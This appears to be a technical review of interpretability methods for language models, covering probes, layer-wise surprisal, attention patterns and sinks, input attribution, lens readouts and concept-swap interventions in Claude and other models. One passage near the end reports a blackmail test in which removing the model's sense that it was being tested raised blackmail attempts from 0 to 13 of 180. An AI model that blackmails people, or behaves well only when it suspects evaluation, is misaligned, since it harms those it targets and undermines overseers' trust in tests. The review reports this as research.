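These figures compare only answers of similar length. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so length alone reached 68.6 percent without this restriction but only 52.4 percent with it. Neither entropy nor the activations did better on every model, but combining them always helped, which suggests that the activations contain some information that entropy doesn't. On Gemma and Qwen, the combination improved on entropy by only about 2 points.

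Internal signals have a clearer advantage when a model is confidently wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, may repeat it with low entropy. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognize correct answers in 11 models. On questions about misconceptions, the probes scored 80 to 97 percent, far better than measures based on the output. On standard questions, the two approaches tied.

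The probes also transferred badly. Those trained on one set of questions scored between 39 and 66 percent on others, though training on several sets together raised the scores to between 73 and 91 percent for most of the larger models. Entropy doesn't have this problem because it requires no training. The researchers also supplied the answers that the probes classified, so the scores may not carry over to answers a model writes itself.

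A fair test should also train a predictor on entropy, just as a probe is trained on activations. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) does this when predicting whether a model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. The predictor trained on entropy reached 72.7 percent, and a probe on the activations scored 3.3 points higher. With only 135 groups of problems, the uncertainty range for that difference was −7.4 to 14.1 points, so the test doesn't show which is better.

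A probe that clearly beats entropy at detecting an error may still not predict whether the model will answer wrongly. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted a wrong intermediate result into multi-step arithmetic problems. In all five model setups, a probe detected the error with an AUROC above 98 percent, while the reported output-based measures reached at most 70 percent. But the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Its signal was present whether the model recovered from the error or repeated it.

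Output probabilities can show more about whether a model's answer is right than asking the model how confident it is. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), log-probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 62 to 80 percent, compared with 53 to 65 percent for confidence expressed in words. But stated confidence also carries information that the probabilities don't. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after accounting for the other.

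### Earlier layers and human reading times

According to surprisal theory, people take longer to read less predictable words. Researchers have long tested this using the final probabilities of language models, and found that larger models often predict reading times worse, even though they predict text better. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) instead calculated surprisal at every layer of 21 models, using the logit lens and, where available, the tuned lens.

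The table shows how much adding surprisal improved a statistical model of human behavior that already included word length and frequency. The figures are gains in log-likelihood per word, in thousandths, averaged over models.

| Human measure | First fifth of the layers | Second fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at a word, Dundee corpus | 16.5 | 17.8 | 10.4 |
| Time before revealing the next word, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
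| Time to choose between two continuations, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 31.8 |

For ordinary reading, the early layers did considerably better than the last ones. Using each model's best layer mostly removed the disadvantage of larger models. The last layers did better for the slower task of choosing a continuation, and often for a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. In tests on 13 languages, the best layer was closer to the end, but usually still not the last.

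Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers resemble human readers because they use less context, as people with limited working memory do. They found that early-layer surprisal was closer to that of a bigram model, which predicts each word only from the one before. But the early layers may have done well partly because they supplied simple word-pair statistics, since the researchers' statistical model didn't include bigram surprisal.

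Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, point out that the 2025 study chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measured the fit on the same data. This can exaggerate the best layer's advantage, but it can't account for the differences in the table, which averages over groups of layers. A useless predictor would improve the fit to 10,000 words by only about 0.05 in the table's units.

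The link between early layers and reading also seems to depend on the text. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes a later study by Kuribayashi's group, which found that early layers fit natural reading better, while deep layers fit the difficulty of complicated syntax better.

Converting a layer's activations into surprisal reduces thousands of numbers to one. *Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) predicted reading times from the complete activations and tested the predictions on text left out of the fit. In English, early-layer activations beat surprisal at predicting how long readers looked at a word the first time. Ordinary final-layer surprisal was better at predicting total reading time, which includes returning to the word. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and other single-number measures often matched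 or beat the activations.

Riccio and Maturo test whether it matters at which layers a word's surprisal changes. They calculate the average depth of these changes, weighted by their size. In a four-layer model, suppose a word's surprisal after the embedding and each layer is 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2 bits. The changes are 4 bits in the first layer and 2 in the second. If we measure depth from 0 to 1 and place each layer at its midpoint, the average depth is (4 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.375) / 6 = 0.21. A word whose surprisal is 8, 8, 8, 4 and 2 bits has an average depth of 0.71, although its final surprisal is the same.

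Across eight collections of reading data and ten models, people read words with a later average depth more slowly than equally surprising words with an earlier one. Adding average depth improved predictions on new text by 0.26 thousandths per word, even with the best single layer already included, compared with 12.05 thousandths from the final surprisal of the same and the preceding word. Shuffling the order of the layers removed the gain, so the gain depends on where the changes happen. It varied widely between collections, and for GPT-2 and Pythia it came almost entirely from one collection each. Riccio and Maturo used publicly released tuned lenses that the lenses' creators have since described as severely undertrained, so the size of the effect could change with better ones.

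## What attention patterns and input attributions show

Attention patterns and input attribution, two of the oldest methods for explaining language models, aim to show which parts of the text made a word likely, which output probabilities don't show. Attention patterns show how much weight each head gives to each earlier position, and input attribution scores each input word by its influence on the prediction.

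Attention patterns and input attributions are easy to confuse because both are usually shown as text with some words highlighted. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, present a web tool that explains models to non-specialists. Its attribution methods measure how much the output depends on each input word, and they don't read the attention weights. But when "France" gets the highest attribution score in "The capital of France is", Eidt and Feldhus take this to mean that the model attends to the word.

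### What an attention weight measures

An attention weight is the share that one position's value vector gets in a head's weighted average. Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, and at the end of the spider prompt each has eleven weights, one per position, so the model computes about 177,000 weights there before it outputs the "8". Any readable picture of them therefore shows only a few heads or an average over many.

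The value vectors also affect what a head adds to the residual stream. Suppose a head at "is" attends to the first token and to "webs". The last column again uses the two-dimensional model in which only the second coordinate affects the margin between "8" and "6".

| Position | Weight | Value after the output matrix | Added to the stream | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.09) | 0.18 |
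| "webs" | 0.1 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 |

"Webs" has a ninth of the first token's attention weight but contributes more than five times as much to the margin. The value's length doesn't determine its contribution either, since a value of (5, 0) at "webs" would leave the margin unchanged. Splitting a head's direct logit attribution by position accounts for each value's length and direction as well as its attention weight.

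Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each weighted value vector in BERT, an older language model. Many heads gave large weights to separator tokens, but these tokens contributed little because their vectors were so short.

### Attention sinks

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. Many heads put most of this weight on the first token, which every later position can see. If that token's value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks (*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, 2024).

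When researchers tried to save memory on long texts by deleting the oldest keys and values, the models' predictions collapsed once the first tokens were gone, although those tokens were far away and usually irrelevant. Keeping just four of them restored most of the quality. Replacing them with line breaks worked too, so their position mattered more than their meaning.

The arithmetic of the softmax explains the collapse. If the sink has a score of 6 and two other tokens have scores of 1, the sink gets 98.7 percent of the weight and the others get about 0.7 percent each. Removing the sink gives the others 50 percent each, so the head adds 75 times as much of their content.

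*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sinks in that model to a single circuit. Because of sinks, the token that receives the most attention is often the least informative for explaining a word. Leaving out the sink and rescaling the other weights is also misleading, because it makes a nearly idle head look as active as any other.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

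The argument about whether attention weights explain predictions began with smaller and simpler models. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied classifiers that read a text with a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence, and then combine the results with a single attention layer.

1. If the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words were important.
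2. In these models they often don't. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving a word out.
3. If the weights explain a prediction, different weights should lead to a different prediction.
4. Often they don't do that either. Shuffling the weights frequently changed the output very little, and the researchers could construct very different weights that gave almost the same output.

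Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, mainly to the last two premises. They objected that Jain and Wallace had built the alternative attention weights separately for each text and inserted them into a network trained to work with its own. In their view, a real alternative would be a complete model that consistently attends to other words and still makes the same predictions.

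They trained such rivals, with some success. They then took each model's attention weights and fixed them in a simpler network that looked at each word in isolation. This network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, and worse with the rivals' weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words were useful. On some datasets, equal weights for all words worked about as well as learned ones, so experiments on those datasets couldn't show much about attention.

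Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the assumption that an explanation has to be the only one. This part of the dispute is about what "explanation" means. Several explanations of a prediction are acceptable if they only have to be plausible, but not if they have to identify what caused this model's output.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because gradients and word removal can also disagree with each other. The recurrent network mixes neighboring words before the attention layer, so the attention weight on a position doesn't apply to the word there alone. Jain and Wallace found that attention agreed more closely with these other measures in models without this mixing.

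Large language models mix information between tokens in every layer. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one attention head at "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", gave a weight of 0.87 to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with each of the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

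The head seems to connect places that don't belong together. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was in a different country. In 98 percent of these sentences, the head at the country's name gave more weight to the misplaced city than to any of the others. But many of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text didn't fit this rule.

The same head can also do unrelated jobs. One early head links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the parts of long words, and helps measure the width of a line. Among years, it attends strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986. Luger and colleagues found this limit by testing each year in turn, after looking at the weights on individual examples hadn't revealed it.

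Another response is to change the model so its attention is easier to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training until most attention weights are exactly zero. In one example, five heads accounted for 80 percent of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. To reach 90 percent, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions on average than GPT-2. However, the explanations describe the retrained model, and the original may have reached its predictions differently.

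### Explaining attention with pairs of features

An attribution graph with frozen attention traced Claude's "Sally" back to "Aunt Sally" earlier in the prompt, but didn't show why a head attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supply this step. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features. The attention score before the softmax then splits into one term for each pair:

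score = sum over features i and j of aᵢ · bⱼ · (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms from constants and reconstruction errors

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i at the attending position, bⱼ is the strength of feature j at the attended position, and W combines the head's query and key matrices and includes the division by √d. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the features' interaction through W is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

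In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attention heads copy the information that "Sally" is an aunt's name from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". They do this by matching a feature for first names with one for titles that precede names. Other heads then carry "Sally" forward, and these respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this account, the researchers weakened the features for aunts' and uncles' names in the keys at "Sally". The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This effect required changing the keys in 3 to 10 percent of all heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. Such self-repair undermines the third premise in the older dispute, because a prediction can stay the same after a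 change in one head's weights even if those weights contributed to it.

The method also shows how heads turn "small" into "large". For the French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit", the heads involved respond partly to features for opposites at the attending position. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features, the model predicted French synonyms of "petit" instead, such as "faible".

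For the question about when World War II ended, the earlier graph traced the answer "B" only to the "B" in the prompt. The new analysis shows that some heads attend to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. These heads generally attend to that feature, but do so more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Error terms still leave part of how the model identifies 1945 as correct unexplained.

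The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of attention heads attends to "banana" when the stated color fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated one. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in these heads' queries on the yellow question, the answer changed to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. A search for an intermediate concept, such as the correct total, could therefore find nothing because the model doesn't need one.

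However, a large contribution to a score may have no effect on the attention weights. Suppose one pair of features adds 4 to the score of every position and another adds 3 to the score of "Sally" alone. The 4 cancels in the softmax, while the 3 makes the weight on "Sally" about 20 times as large relative to the others. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every position but still have to look by hand for the ones that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Because the softmax can change which contributions matter, *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) applies it before deciding which features specialize in directing or attracting attention.

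Ordinary autoencoders learn to reconstruct the whole residual stream, most of which may be irrelevant to a given attention head, while query-key transcoders learn features for attention. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* notes that much of the variation in attention scores is among low scores, which the softmax turns into weights near zero. It therefore trains its dictionaries on the parts of the queries and keys that most affect the attention pattern.

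In November 2026, nuppal described separate query and key dictionaries for every layer of GPT-2, with roughly 10 to 20 features active per token in each. Each attention score then involves at most about 400 pairs of query and key features. To check the fit, one rebuilds the query and key from the active features and compares the resulting attention pattern with the original.

Another approach is to look for readable directions in the queries and keys themselves. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) uses covariances to split a head's query-key space into a few low-dimensional parts, then attributes the score to each part. Online tools have begun to include similar accounts, such as Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which list the pairs of features behind a link between positions.

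### Attribution to the words of the input

Input attribution skips the internal steps and asks how the score of the output depends on each input token. The simplest method multiplies a token's embedding by the gradient of the score. Integrated gradients uses an average gradient instead, taken while all the embeddings grow together from a baseline, often zero, to their real values:

contribution of token i = (embeddingᵢ − baselineᵢ) · average gradient along the path

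In principle, these contributions add up to the difference between the real input's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. Removal methods delete or mask words and measure how the score changes. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the effect of adding a word over every combination of other words that could already be present.

Suppose the score of "8" depends on "webs" and "legs" as follows, where each variable is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not:

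score = webs + webs × legs²

The score is 2 when both words are present. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses a function of this form to compare methods.

| Method | "webs" | "legs" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Removing one word at a time | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

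All four calculations are correct. They differ because "legs" matters only together with "webs", and each method divides that joint effect differently. Baniecki and colleagues propose reporting the joint effect separately, which here leaves 1 for "webs" alone and 0 for "legs" alone. In a small transformer that adds integers, they found that the score of a number after a minus sign came mostly from its interaction with the sign.

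Like ablation inside the model, the methods also have the problem of comparing the real input with inputs that may never occur. A half-strength embedding doesn't correspond to any token, and nobody would write "The number of on the animal that spins webs is".

### "Noir" and the question being asked

When a model writes text, its own earlier words become part of the input, which also complicates attribution. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." Integrated gradients can explain "noir" in at least two ways.

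If every earlier token can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective such as "noir" likely. Limiting credit to the prompt shifts most of it to "black". The method then keeps "Le chien est" unchanged in the model's input and varies only the prompt. One can also explain the entire French sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens and dividing the credit for the total among the words of the prompt.

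Nguyen calls the full statement of such a question an attribution contract. It specifies the score, what stays fixed, the output to explain, how the model generates it, and which inputs can receive credit. The paper defines the self-attribution fallacy as treating credit for the model's own words as evidence that the prompt was unimportant. For example, if a summary contains an invented fact, the preceding words of the summary may get most of the credit for it. A passage in the source document could still have prompted the error, and finding that passage requires an attribution that assigns credit only within the document.

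Fixing the generated words changes more than the totals. Suppose the score of "noir" is

score = black × prefix + 0.7 × French

where "prefix" stands for "Le chien est", "French" is the word in the instruction, and every variable is 1. When everything varies, integrated gradients gives 0.5 to "black", 0.5 to the prefix and 0.7 to "French". With the prefix fixed, "black" gets 1 and "French" still gets 0.7, so the order of the two prompt words reverses.

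Nguyen measured this on 120 factual questions with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. With all tokens eligible, the shares of total attribution by absolute size were as follows.

| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| The question | 25% |
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The system prompt | 10% |
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |

Much of the last share went to the start-of-text token, so attention sinks can distort gradient methods too. Fixing the model's own words changed about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens.

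The choice of score had a similar effect. The ranking of prompt tokens for a word's logit had a correlation of only 0.57 with the ranking for its log-probability. For example, a prompt word that favors every color equally would raise the logit of "noir" more than its log-probability.

Completeness was unreliable on OLMoE. As the embeddings grow from the baseline, the router switches between experts, causing jumps in the score that the gradient doesn't capture. With 200 steps along the path, the median error was 47 percent of the change in score. It fell to 17 percent when Nguyen fixed the experts to those used for the real input.

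Deleting tokens in order of attribution still reduced the score faster than deleting them in random order for 91 percent of the words tested. Random order is a weak baseline, and the experiment covered only short answers, but the result shows that attributions can identify influential words even when they don't sum correctly.

### Attributing an answer to its sources

Removal works well with larger pieces of text, because a document without one of its sentences is still a normal document. ContextCite (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random sets of sentences from the context, measures how the probability of the original answer changes each time, and fits a linear model that gives each sentence a score. This requires running the language model many times for every answer.

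Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use attention weights to avoid most of that cost:

score of a source = sum over heads of (head's coefficient × average weight from the answer to the source)

The method learns a coefficient for each attention head once, from experiments that remove sources in other examples. Heads whose weights predict the effect of removing a source get large coefficients, while those that mostly attend to attention sinks can get coefficients near zero. For a new answer, the method needs only the attention weights. It performed about as well as methods that use many removals, and dropping the sources it ranked low improved the model's answers to questions.

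This result partly supports both sides of the 2019 dispute. A simple average of the attention weights can mislead, but the weights do contain information about which sources an answer depends on. The fixed coefficients remain a weakness, because a head with several unrelated functions gets the same coefficient for all of them.

### Comparison with feature readouts

These methods and the feature readouts would give different information about the "8" in the spider prompt.

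| Method | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | which positions a head drew on | what it copied, and whether that affected "8" |
| Pairs of features | why a head attended to "webs" | why it didn't attend elsewhere, unless one compares positions |
| Input attribution | that "webs" and "legs" raised the score of "8" | the intermediate concept "spider" |
| Feature readout | that "spider" is active at some layer and position | which words of the prompt led to it |

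Input attribution can't list "spider", because the word isn't in the input. It would also miss the citrus fruits in the copying experiment, unless they affected the copied words. A lens can show "spider", but it doesn't show whether the model needed "spins" as well as "webs". Deleting "spins" and checking the readout again would test this.

The methods also differ in the access they need. Removal requires only the probability of the original answer, so outsiders can use it on a commercial model whose interface provides that number. Gradients, attention weights and feature readouts require access to the model itself.

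With that access, one can combine the two approaches by attributing the strength of the "spider" feature, instead of the logit of "8", to the prompt's words. In terms of Nguyen's contract, this changes only the score and the output to explain. The result shows which words activated "spider", but not whether the model used "spider" to reach "8".

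## Information that can be read and information the model uses

To find out whether the model used "spider" to reach "8", we have to separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Someone can decode the concept from an activation. A lens or a probe is enough to show this.
- Changing the concept inside the model changes the output. Showing this takes an intervention.
- The model ordinarily relies on the concept. Showing this takes an intervention, plus evidence that the model reaches its answer the same way when nobody intervenes.

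An intervention can change a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, adding enough of the direction for "6" just before the unembedding makes a model answer "6" to any question. An intervention can also miss something the model relies on, because self-repair can hide the effect of removing it.

### A readable signal with almost no effect

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, give an example of information that can be read but has little influence. They asked Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English text, about 25 facts and put a false name into each question in five ways. In 25 of the 125 prompts, the model answered as if the false name were correct, even though the right name was among the J-lens's top ten words.

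They also trained a linear probe on 640 other prompts to distinguish true premises from false ones, and at its best layer it was right 77 percent of the time. But when they removed the probe's direction while the model wrote, the right answer returned in none of the 25 cases, and the text changed in only three. Removing the J-lens direction for the false name restored the right answer in 11 cases. Removing a random direction, the direction for an unrelated word or the direction for the right name restored it in none.

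Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to decode a concept doesn't give control over what the model says. The conclusion is sound, but their test put the probe at a disadvantage. The probe's accuracy peaked at layer 10, but they removed its direction at layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was only about 61 percent. Deleting a signal that a premise is false also seems unlikely to make a model correct it, so strengthening the signal would have been a fairer test.

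### Ablation, steering and the coordinate swap

Most interventions on a concept use one of three operations. Ablation removes an activation's component along the concept's direction v:

h′ = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where the researcher chooses the strength α. The coordinate swap exchanges two concepts, such as "spider" and "ant".

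1. Put the two J-lens vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix V.
2. Find the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to the activation: c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V.
3. Exchange the two amounts. Call the result σ(c).
4. Add the difference to the activation: h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c), with α = 1 for an ordinary swap.

Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (1, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 1, 5). The activation is then the sum of 2 times the "spider" vector, 1 times the "ant" vector, and a third coordinate of 5 that neither vector contributes to.

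| Operation | Activation | Amount of "spider" | Amount of "ant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 5) | 2 | 1 |
| Ablate "spider" | (0, 1, 5) | −1 | 1 |
| Steer toward "ant", α = 2 | (5, 3, 5) | 2 | 3 |
| Swap | (3, 2, 5) | 1 | 2 |
| Swap at double strength | (3, 3, 5) | 0 | 3 |

Ablation removes too much here because the two vectors overlap, so it also removes some of "ant". Steering leaves "spider" in place, and a large α can produce an activation that no text would. The size of the swap depends on how strongly the two concepts are already present, which keeps the change modest, but the swap does almost nothing if neither is present.

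The pseudoinverse matters because of the same overlap. The activation's dot product is 3 with the "spider" vector and 4 with the "ant" vector, so comparing dot products would wrongly make "ant" look stronger.

A change in the output is hard to interpret without a comparison. Each of these controls tests a different alternative explanation:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Change a random direction by the same amount | Any disturbance of this size would have changed the output |
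| Change another concept of the same kind | Any animal or country would have had this effect |
| Swap the answers instead of the intermediate concepts | The intermediate's direction already contains the answer |
| Hold part of the activation at its original value | The change works by re-creating the concept elsewhere |

### Swapping the hidden step in a question

When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, Claude's top answer changed from "8" to "6". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports a swap that worked across languages. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answers with the Chinese word for "big", while the English words "big" and "bigger" appear in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped these for "long" and "longer", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "long".

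The team tested such swaps on 50 two-hop questions, in which the model needs one unspoken fact to find another. They picked each replacement at random from the same category and counted a swap as successful if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

However, the direction for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8". Swapping in "ant" would then add some "6" without any second step. Similarly, "France" and "Paris" might share a general French component, to which the model adds "capital" to get Paris. If so, swapping the answers should work at the same depth as swapping the intermediates. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers. The outside researchers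 who reproduced the work on Qwen3.6-27B found less separation, and on some prompts the two swaps were about equally effective. So the objection may hold for some facts in some models.

For the prompt "(4+17)*2+7=", replacing the intermediate result 42 with 63 in Sonnet 4.5's activations made the model favor 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it favor 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced, so the inserted representation can't have already contained the answer. The middle layers also contained "doubled", and replacing this with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

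The swaps didn't work for every step of the calculation. Replacing 17 or 4 with another number had almost no effect, although the model needs both. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the first addition happens outside the J-space, the part of an activation that a few J-lens vectors can account for.

### The part of a concept that the lens captures

The J-space holds only a small share of any activation, so the same concept may have other representations that matter as much. To test this, the team built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the J-lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split each direction into a sum of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The sum typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance. The table shows how often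 swapping each part produced the expected answer on 90 two-hop questions.

| Part swapped | Expected answer on top |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

The smaller part of the direction had the larger effect. The remainder seems to work mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, because blocking that route removed most of the effect (last row). But the block also keeps the original concept in the J-space. If the remainder now represents France while the J-space still contains "China", the activations contain evidence for both. The 6 percent may understate the effect the remainder would have without this conflict.

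The contrast was sharper when Claude only had to name something it had chosen. If it had chosen soccer, for example, the team tried to make it report rugby. Swapping the part inside the J-space moved the new item into the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for an equally large change to the remainder.

### One swap across many questions

If the model has a general-purpose representation of France, a single change to it should alter the answers to many different questions. To test this, researchers gave Claude prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak", and each time made the same change to its activations, replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China". Claude then gave China's capital, language and continent.

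They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals together, and none of 48 for number words. Doubling the strength raised the total to 101.

Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction. This is a practical limit of the method, since there is then little to exchange. The model might compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or it might represent them in directions that the lens misidentifies. In the arithmetic prompt, swaps also mostly failed on numbers that the prompt supplied, but they worked on numbers that the model had computed.

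The country results support a narrower claim than the two-hop results. The word "France" appears in these prompts, so changing its direction at every position is similar to editing the word. The experiment shows that many later computations use the same direction, but not that the model had inferred anything.

### The Spanish passage

A model may not use a concept in a given task, even if the concept is present, readable and easy to change. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a passage in Spanish that never named its language, followed by one of several tasks. For each task, they swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" in the model's activations at the positions of the question.

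| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language | Yes | Yes |

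For the last task, the passage contained a French sentence. The team groups the author, greeting and currency questions as one kind of task, flexible inference, making four kinds in all. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all four. Across eight passages, the swap changed the model's reports and inferences on nearly every trial but had almost no effect on how it continued the text or detected the French sentence.

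The swap shows that the model doesn't need the word "Spanish" at the question's positions to keep writing in Spanish. Someone monitoring only the readouts would have found "Spanish" there while the model was writing Spanish and concluded that it explained the model's choice of language. The model may still need something at the passage's own positions, which the swap didn't change. The passage is also full of Spanish words that the model can continue from directly.

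A related experiment used passages with lines of roughly equal width, which Claude can continue by starting a new line at about the right place. When asked for the width of a line, Claude answered 46, and numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. Swapping the forties for the sixties at every position changed the answer to 65. When asked for the first letter of the number, Claude answered "F", or "S" after the swap. But when Claude continued the text, no numbers appeared in the readout, and the swap didn't affect the line breaks. As in the test where Claude had to supply an adjective, the model must have used information that the readout didn't show.

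The team's explanation is that the model uses the J-space for tasks in which it has to report a concept or apply it in a way the prompt specifies, but not for routine processing. They acknowledge that they can't predict which kind a new task will be. Without such predictions, the explanation risks becoming circular, because a task would count as routine exactly when the swap fails.

### Removing the strongest words from every position

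In a broader test, the team ablated the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position in a range of layers, except those for the ten most likely next tokens. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the range was widest. The ablation changed the top prediction much less on ordinary text.

In tests on 14 kinds of task, Sonnet 4.5 kept almost all of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and find answers in a text. It fell well below the normal level of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on tasks such as translation, summarization, analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical word problems dropped less when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from its own output.

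Sparing the likely next tokens doesn't protect words the model would have written a little later, and J-lens vectors include effects on later words. Some of the damage to translations and sonnets could therefore come from making the right words harder to write. This explanation doesn't fit the two-hop questions, where the model never writes the missing concept.

### Does an intervention only force or forbid a word?

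A J-lens direction is defined to make a word more likely, so an intervention may only promote or suppress that word. For example, when Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the right name on prompts that Minerva normally answered correctly, the model wrote that the Mona Lisa "was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter". Word suppression may also explain their 11 corrected answers. With the false name suppressed, the model might then have produced the next most likely name, which was often the right one.

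Ablating a concept doesn't always make its word less likely. In one experiment, Claude was given a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Ablating "France" in the early workspace layers made Claude about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, while ablating another country had a much smaller effect. The model apparently needs the concept in those layers to avoid answering "France". Ablating "France" in the late workspace layers did suppress the word.

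In another experiment, Claude read that its last choice, A, had made it either happy or sad, and had to reply with A or B. Words such as "repeat" appeared in the lens in the happy version, and words such as "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these words changed the choice from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one, even though the answer contains none of them.

The objection is stronger when the model writes at length. In the blackmail test, the team ablated words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from the model's activations. The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The team concludes that recognizing the test helped prevent blackmail. But ablation also makes the model less likely to write these words, and leaving out "this is a simulation" may change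 its later reasoning. Banning the words from the output while leaving the activations alone would help separate the two effects.

A direction for a single token only approximates the concept, so ablating it may leave part of the concept behind. Strengthening the ablation to compensate also increases the effect of any error in the direction. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one. Even a targeted change can have side effects; in Minerva, for example, removing the false name's direction made 3 of the 25 answers worse.

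### Testing readouts as detectors

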